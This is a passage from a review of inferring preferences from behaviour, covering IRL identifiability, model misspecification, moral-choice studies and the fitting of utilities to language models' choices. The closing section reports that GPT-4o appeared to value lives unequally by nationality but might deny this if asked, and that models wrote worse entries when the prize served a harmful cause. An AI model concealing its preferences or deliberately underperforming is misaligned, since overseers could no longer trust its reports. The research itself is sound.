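The distance between them is 0.98, almost the maximum. Someone with weights of −2 and −10 would be at distance 0 from Ana.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of distance limits regret, the loss from following one reward when another is correct. Optimising one reward causes only a small loss under another that is close to it, relative to the range of possible results. If the two are far apart, some choice that looks like an improvement under one will cause a large loss under the other. An earlier measure, EPIC, removes shaping and scale but ignores how the environment works, and Skalse and colleagues show that it gives neither guarantee in this strong form.

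However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment. In a town where the economical road takes two minutes longer but saves a litre of fuel, Ana and Ben both prefer it. If that is the only choice they face, the distance between their preferences is 0. The measure compares what their preferences imply for the choices available to them, so a researcher has to specify those choices.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

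Real people don't follow any of the three standard models exactly, so it matters how badly a wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate give precise conditions under which the observer still recovers the right ranking of policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking of policies correct |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum-entropy | A wrong weight on randomness |
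| Optimal | None |

If the observer needs to know only which policies are best, the Boltzmann-rational model can be used for a much wider range of agents. It works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, even if its other choices don't follow the softmax rule.

Errors about the environment or the discount factor are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance from the true one that is at least 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it. In the lake example, a potential that cancels exactly at the assumed discount factor leaves a remainder at the true one, and the remainder grows with the potential. This is worrying because the standard models all discount at a constant rate, while experiments suggest that many people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over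 long ones.

Small errors in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred preference. If a driver takes the motorway on 50.1 per cent of trips, a softmax fit with β = 1 gives the motorway a reward 0.004 higher than the back road. If we estimate 49.9 per cent instead, the back road's reward is 0.004 higher. Once we remove scale, these are opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on nearly indifferent agents, and requiring rewards of some minimum size would exclude them.

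All these results describe what can go wrong, which may not be typical. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study in which Chan, Critch and Dragan tried many models of human irrationality. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. So it is worth improving the model of the agent, even though no theorem guarantees that an almost correct model gives an almost correct reward.

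### When nobody knows how the agent plans

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is trying to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

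Their first result is that any reward fits any policy. The proof pairs the reward with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Ben's log is therefore compatible with a wish to burn as much petrol as possible, if he plans badly enough to produce the logged actions instead. A perfect maximiser of a reward R also acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. If someone acts on Ben's behalf, then whatever policy they follow, some reward that fits his log makes their loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

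Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to identify an agent's preferences, even though it seems simpler to suppose that Ben is competent and wants to save petrol than that he wants to waste it and gets every decision backwards. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd explanations of any policy.

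- Ben wants nothing, and his planner always produces his actual policy.
- Ben gets one point for each action that his policy prescribes and none for any other, and his planner takes the action with the most points.
- Ben loses one point for each action that his policy prescribes, and his planner takes the action with the fewest points.

We can turn a program for any correct explanation into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three absurd explanations each consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, so they are all close to this minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a short instruction too, so any sensible explanation has an opposite of almost the same length.

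A small difference in length could still favour one explanation. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of five bits gives odds of 32 to 1. But those odds depend on the choice of programming language. Watching Ben for longer would not change them, because both explanations predict the same actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every bias precisely, including how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone presents the question differently. This part of the argument, which the paper presents as a conjecture, is weaker because human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest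 program for it might well combine goals with biases. Even then, the opposite explanation would be only slightly longer.

A later note, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues more simply that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest must come from elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't justify. One might assume, for example, that Ben's careful decisions reflect his wishes better than his hurried ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

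### Ways to narrow the possibilities

**Several environments.** Observing Ana when jams are rare and again when they are common would separate the three attitudes. If her choices imply that the motorway is worth −24 with 20 per cent jams and −28 with 40 per cent, then a clear day must be worth −20 and a jam −40. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar general theorem, that a reward inferred from sufficiently different environments will work in new ones, even if it isn't exactly the agent's own. But Ana has to know that jams have become more common, or the observer will mistake her ignorance for a preference. The observer also can't tell from more environments whether she is a maximiser or a minimiser, because a perfect minimiser of −R acts like a perfect maximiser of R in all of them.

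If an experimenter paid Ben to use as little petrol as possible, his reward would be fairly clear, and the experimenter could learn how he plans from his mistakes. The experimenter could then assume that he plans the same way on ordinary days. According to Skalse and Abate, researchers who tried in 2019 to learn a model of the agent and its reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties. The assumption that people plan the same way when nobody is paying them is also normative.

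Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats it. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he is ahead. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, but either could lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could look beyond her actions and check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know what the program's variables stood for, and for a human brain that is much harder.

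**A representative reward.** Sometimes an observer has to act without further evidence about which reward is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they choose among the rewards that fit. Some pick one arbitrarily, and it may be wrong. Others optimise for the worst case, which can make them too cautious. A third group minimises the average loss. Lazzati and Metelli improve on this third group by deriving a formula for the centroid, or average, of a bounded set of the rewards that fit.

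Planning with the average reward works because a policy's expected total is linear in the reward. When 40 per cent of days are jammed, the motorway is worth −28, −24 or −18, depending on the driver's attitude to jams. The average is −23.3, so a planner that treats the three attitudes as equally likely should choose the motorway over the back road, which is worth −25. A method that picked one attitude arbitrarily might pick that of the driver who hates jams and choose the back road.

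The average depends on which rewards the observer includes and how much weight each one gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. For example, if a left turn leads to one destination, a right turn leads to a choice of two, and the rewards of all three are random, the best destination is on the right two thirds of the time. Equal weighting therefore assumes that a driver is more likely to turn right. That assumption may be reasonable, but Lazzati and Metelli avoid it by designing weights that treat all policies as equally likely before the observer has any evidence.

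Other researchers look for a reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour, even if it isn't the agent's own. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) does this for a player who responds to an opponent's policy, and aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses. Such a reward is enough to predict the player, but it doesn't reveal why the player responds that way.

### Why recognition is easier than explanation

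To recognise agents, we only need numbers that stay similar for one agent and differ between agents. The procedure that produces them can therefore be based on a false model, as it was for the simulated employers. Ben's profile would identify him equally well whether he was competently trying to save petrol or incompetently trying to waste it.

Ambiguity can still make an agent harder to recognise if the fitting procedure resolves it differently each time. If an observer forbade negative weights when fitting the reference set but not the query set, the same behaviour could produce two different profiles. Applying the same convention to both sets prevents this, even if the convention is arbitrary. Scale can also be worth keeping. It makes it harder to compare what people want, but it partly reflects how consistently they choose, which was very stable in some of the retests.

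If a fit includes only time and fuel, it can give the same weights to a driver who is saving petrol and one who is avoiding lorries. It can also give different weights to drivers who have the same preferences but different beliefs. Suppose a driver has Ana's weights, −1 per minute and −5 per litre, but wrongly believes that the motorway takes 30 minutes instead of 20. To her the motorway scores −40 and the back road −33, so with β = 1 she takes the back road on 99.9 per cent of trips. An observer who assumes that she knows the real times, and fixes her time weight at −1, will calculate a fuel weight of about −22, which makes her profile look more like Ben's than Ana's. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* explains that when a model leaves out part of the agent's situation, the fitted reward can reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints as well as its preferences.

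We can use labelled logs to check whether a profile recognises this driver, and it probably will for as long as she believes the motorway is slow. But the error in her fitted fuel weight won't show up in the logs, because the weight predicts her choices perfectly. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay on how people attribute preferences to one another, distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what they want so that we can satisfy it. Someone who relied on the fitted weight to help this driver would send her along the back road. If someone told her the real travel time, she would switch to the motorway on about 95 per cent of trips, while the fitted weights would predict no change.

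## Reading a person's values from their choices

A program can copy Ben's routes without a record of his reasons for taking them, but it needs a description of what he values to make a decision for him that he has never made himself. His fitted weights imply how many minutes a litre of petrol is worth to him. Treating weights that predict someone's choices as a description of that person's values requires several more assumptions.

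The weights inferred from a person's choices show their values only if the features being weighted are those values. Ben may save petrol because he cares about money or because he cares about the climate. If his filling station switched to an expensive fuel that didn't harm the climate, he would keep saving fuel if he cared about money, but might start taking the motorway if he cared about the climate. Comparing people also requires that they mean the same thing by each value. If comfort means a quiet road to Ana and a wide one to Ben, equal weights on comfort don't show that they agree.

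A weighted sum assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, at a constant rate. This assumption fails for a driver who refuses to drive past a school at nine in the morning, however much time it would save. Finally, the choices have to express the person's values, rather than habits, false beliefs or a lack of alternatives.

Economists have argued about this last assumption for decades. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy at different prices, without asking what they think or feel. This approach is now known as revealed preference. If Ana buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. To be consistent, she shouldn't buy the other basket on a day when she can afford both. If someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can find a utility function that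 reproduces them.

Amartya Sen objected that people also choose out of politeness or duty. His example is a guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one. Her choices look inconsistent, because removing other apples shouldn't make this one less attractive, but they make sense once we know about manners. Consistent choices can also be a poor guide to a person's values, since someone can be consistently misinformed. Behavioural economists add that people often keep the default option, so the same person can reveal different preferences on two versions of a form with different defaults. A utility function may still summarise such choices well, but we need a further argument to show that it describes what is good or important to the person.

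### Learning what values mean, then how much they matter

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of named values and explicitly assume that everyone in the society roughly agrees on what each one means. They also assume that a trajectory's score for a value is the sum of its steps' scores, and that each agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with no negative weights, and considers anything else only to break ties. The method has two stages.

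In the first stage, the program learns what each value means from experts' comparisons of pairs of trajectories. The experts consider one value at a time and indicate which trajectory does better on it and by how much. The degree of difference follows the softmax rule with β = 1, so comfort scores of −1 and −2 give 0.73. A neural network learns to score each step so that the trajectories' total scores reproduce these comparisons. The degree matters because a network trained only on which trip was more comfortable could make the differences between comfort scores too large, and the weight on comfort would then be too small.

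In the second stage, the program watches one agent and fits its weights by maximum-entropy IRL, with the learned scores as the features.

The first test simulated a firefighter in a burning high-rise whose choices could serve two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving as many people as possible, no matter what. Evacuating people from a fierce fire serves proximity but may be unprofessional, because the firefighter could die. The program learned what the two values mean from 10,000 comparisons, well enough to order about 99 per cent of random pairs of trajectories correctly. It then recovered the weights that six agents gave the two values to within 0.002.

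The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (using little fuel), comfort (lower on faster roads) and efficiency (saving time). The program learned the meanings of the values almost perfectly, but often got their weights wrong. The table lists weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the true and recovered weights ranked two random trajectories the same way.

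| True weights | Recovered weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The agent in the first row doesn't care about fuel, and cares twice as much about time as about comfort. According to the recovered weights, it cares somewhat about fuel, and almost as much about comfort as about time. Yet a driver with those weights would take the same routes as the agent from every starting point, except where two routes tie. Roads that save fuel in this network also tend to save time, so the fit can shift weight between the two without changing the behaviour.

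The error would matter if someone used the recovered weights to make a new kind of choice. Suppose a new route gains 1.5 units of comfort, loses 1 unit of efficiency and uses the same fuel. With the true weights, its score changes by 0.33 × 1.5 − 0.67 = −0.175, so the agent would reject it. With the recovered weights, the change is 0.405 × 1.5 − 0.447 = +0.16, so a program acting for the agent would accept it.

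The researchers gave the program each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of trips, so more data would not have helped. The firefighters were probably easier to read partly because they chose somewhat randomly, while the drivers always took their best route and so revealed less about the alternatives. All the agents were simulated and designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real people making sequences of decisions, and they acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may disagree about what the values mean.

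### Fitting moral weights to real people

The Moral Machine, a website launched by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with up to twenty kinds of character, including children, doctors, criminals and pets. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) described each outcome by 18 abstract features, such as being young or a doctor, and estimated how much weight each person gave each feature. Their model uses the softmax rule to calculate the probability of each choice.

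The researchers used eight of each person's answers for fitting and five for testing. Eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model relies on partial pooling and also learns which weights are correlated. For instance, someone who gives priority to infants probably also gives priority to pregnant women. Much of each person's moral profile must therefore come from other people's answers. Predictions improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, and were more accurate than those of models that left out either the individual or the group. The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph.

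A model that uses one set of weights for everybody predicts choices in these dilemmas fairly well. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), such a model predicted about 76 per cent of choices. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports 95 to 98 per cent accuracy on data from 1.3 million people, but that figure measures how well a short summary of their fitted preferences reproduces the group's decision, not how well the method predicts one person's choices.

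Studies of kidney allocation have many more answers per person. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the main study, with 52 people, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Models fitted to each person separately were 89 per cent accurate on average, and 91 per cent in a smaller study with fewer features.

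Fitting a separate model to each person seems worthwhile for choices about who should receive a kidney. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that individual models predicted these choices better than group models on two datasets. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises an earlier proposal for matching donors with patients because it used a single set of scores for the whole public, even though the people surveyed disagreed widely.

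### Whether people give the same answer twice

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session, changing the order of the patients and features to make the repetition harder to notice. On three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time. On three that divided the participants, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted each person's usual answer to these harder cases would therefore still be wrong about one time in eight. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed at least one answer.

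Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. The software asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. People changed their answers most when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the softmax rule predicts.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. With linear models, models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 83 per cent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 78 per cent. Some of the disagreement within a person comes from having only 60 answers to fit, since simulated people who followed one fixed rule agreed with themselves only 89 per cent of the time. The models of different people were less noisy because they used all of each person's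 sessions, so the true gap is probably wider than five percentage points. Even so, one session of moral choices seems a poor way to recognise somebody.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers also measured how much each person's fitted model changed between sessions. The individual models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people less stable than the median on both measures than for people more stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers reduced the gap to 5 points but was less accurate for every group.

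Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a program acting for them should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what matters to them, in which case it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

### What separate choices leave out

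Some values concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose Carla thinks that each region should receive kidneys in proportion to its number of patients. Whether she would give the next kidney to patient A depends on where the previous ones went, but the survey shows her only patients A and B. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call such values inseparable and prove that the most strongly inseparable ones cannot be detected from separate comparisons, even by a researcher who knows that they might exist. Others do affect the answers, but a researcher who fits a standard model will mistake them for something else.

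Forced choices also make indifference and conflict look the same. Flanigan and Si contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag with one that will kill either your mother or a thousand strangers. Someone might choose at random in both cases, and a softmax fit would then assign equal value to the two options in each. But in the second case they may care strongly about both sides and have no way to weigh them against each other, so an exchange rate between family and strangers would misrepresent their values.

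People's stated values can also differ from what they do, as the mismatch between written and physical tests of effort suggests. The kidney and Moral Machine answers have no consequences for anyone, so we don't know whether the same people would choose the same way in a hospital.

### Modelling bias, asking and teaching

One response is to build the person's biases into the model. If someone tends to choose the patient on the left, a researcher can include a term for left-hand position when fitting the model, then leave it out of the description of that person's values. This correction is easy to justify because hardly anyone would say that a patient's position should affect who gets a kidney. But a negative weight on obesity could reflect a prejudice or a considered view about who will benefit from a transplant. Because the choices would look the same either way, the researcher can't tell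 from observation which parts of the behaviour count as mistakes and has to make a normative assumption.

Asking people can provide some of what is missing. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which people discussed three kidney choices, knowing they were also recommending a policy for future cases. This gives someone like Carla a chance to mention proportionality. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities first, then using those descriptions to interpret their choices. They also propose letting people answer that they can't decide, which in their simulations greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. But if Carla's stated priorities conflict with her choices, someone still has to decide which to follow.

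Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the person and the machine as partners in a game. Both have the same reward function, but only the person knows it at the start, so the person has a reason to teach the machine. Ben's usual trips show only that he would give up more than ten minutes to save a litre. If he knows that his car is learning from him, he can accept a detour that adds 14 minutes per litre saved and then refuse one that adds 16, which shows that his limit is between 14 and 16 minutes.

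The car has to distinguish Ben's teaching from his normal driving, because an exaggerated demonstration would otherwise mislead it. The method also assumes that he knows his own reward function, which is doubtful for people who often change their answers to hard questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the machine learns to act as the person wants without stating explicitly what any particular value means.

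### Values inferred from AI models' choices

Researchers have put similar choices to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome x varies randomly around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², so the probability of preferring x to y is

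P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This does the same job as the softmax rule but lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others.

The fit got better as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. The researchers estimated this ratio by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people in each country and calculating which numbers had equal utility. Such ratios are sensitive to the fit. If a is the same for two countries, the ratio is exp((b₂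 − b₁)/a), so modest differences in utility can become large differences in the apparent value of a life.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the claim of coherence. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model with coherent values should choose an outcome over the same alternative at least as often when the outcome becomes more desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, and counted how often this held across all seven versions. The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time.

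Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 points, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score by nine points.

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is very strict. If a chooser's true probability of picking an outcome rose steadily from 20 to 80 per cent over the seven versions, and each version got 20 independent answers, chance alone would produce at least one fall in the observed rate about four times in five. Chance probably explains much less of the models' failures, because the researchers used settings that make answers as repeatable as possible. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will often be far apart in value, so cycles should be rare, while neighbouring versions of one outcome test much finer distinctions.

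Other studies find that the answer depends on the kind of consistency tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies six tests from revealed preference theory, including transitivity and whether adding an irrelevant option changes the choice. It separates how coherent models are about economic content from how well they ignore economically irrelevant features of a question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), shuffling the questions or swapping the two patients changed some of the models' choices but had no clear effect on which attributes they prioritized. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking a moral question in several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide.

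Judging amounts consistently is harder than ranking options consistently. If a model judges that Ana would pay £300 for one flight and £240 for another, it should also judge that a £60 price difference would leave her indifferent between them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on such judgments about flights, flats and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies. They can affect users, because software agents increasingly use a language model to estimate what their user would pay and then act on the estimate.

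Even a consistent ranking may not guide what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues describe their data as stated preferences, because the answers have no consequences. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how they would play the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model won.

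In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without being told the prize.

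The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, so they were able to write better. The prizes also affected their writing, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated prize. The fitted utilities therefore predict what these models choose when asked, but provide no evidence that the models were trying to bring about the outcomes they preferred. Other behaviour may follow the utilities more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused.
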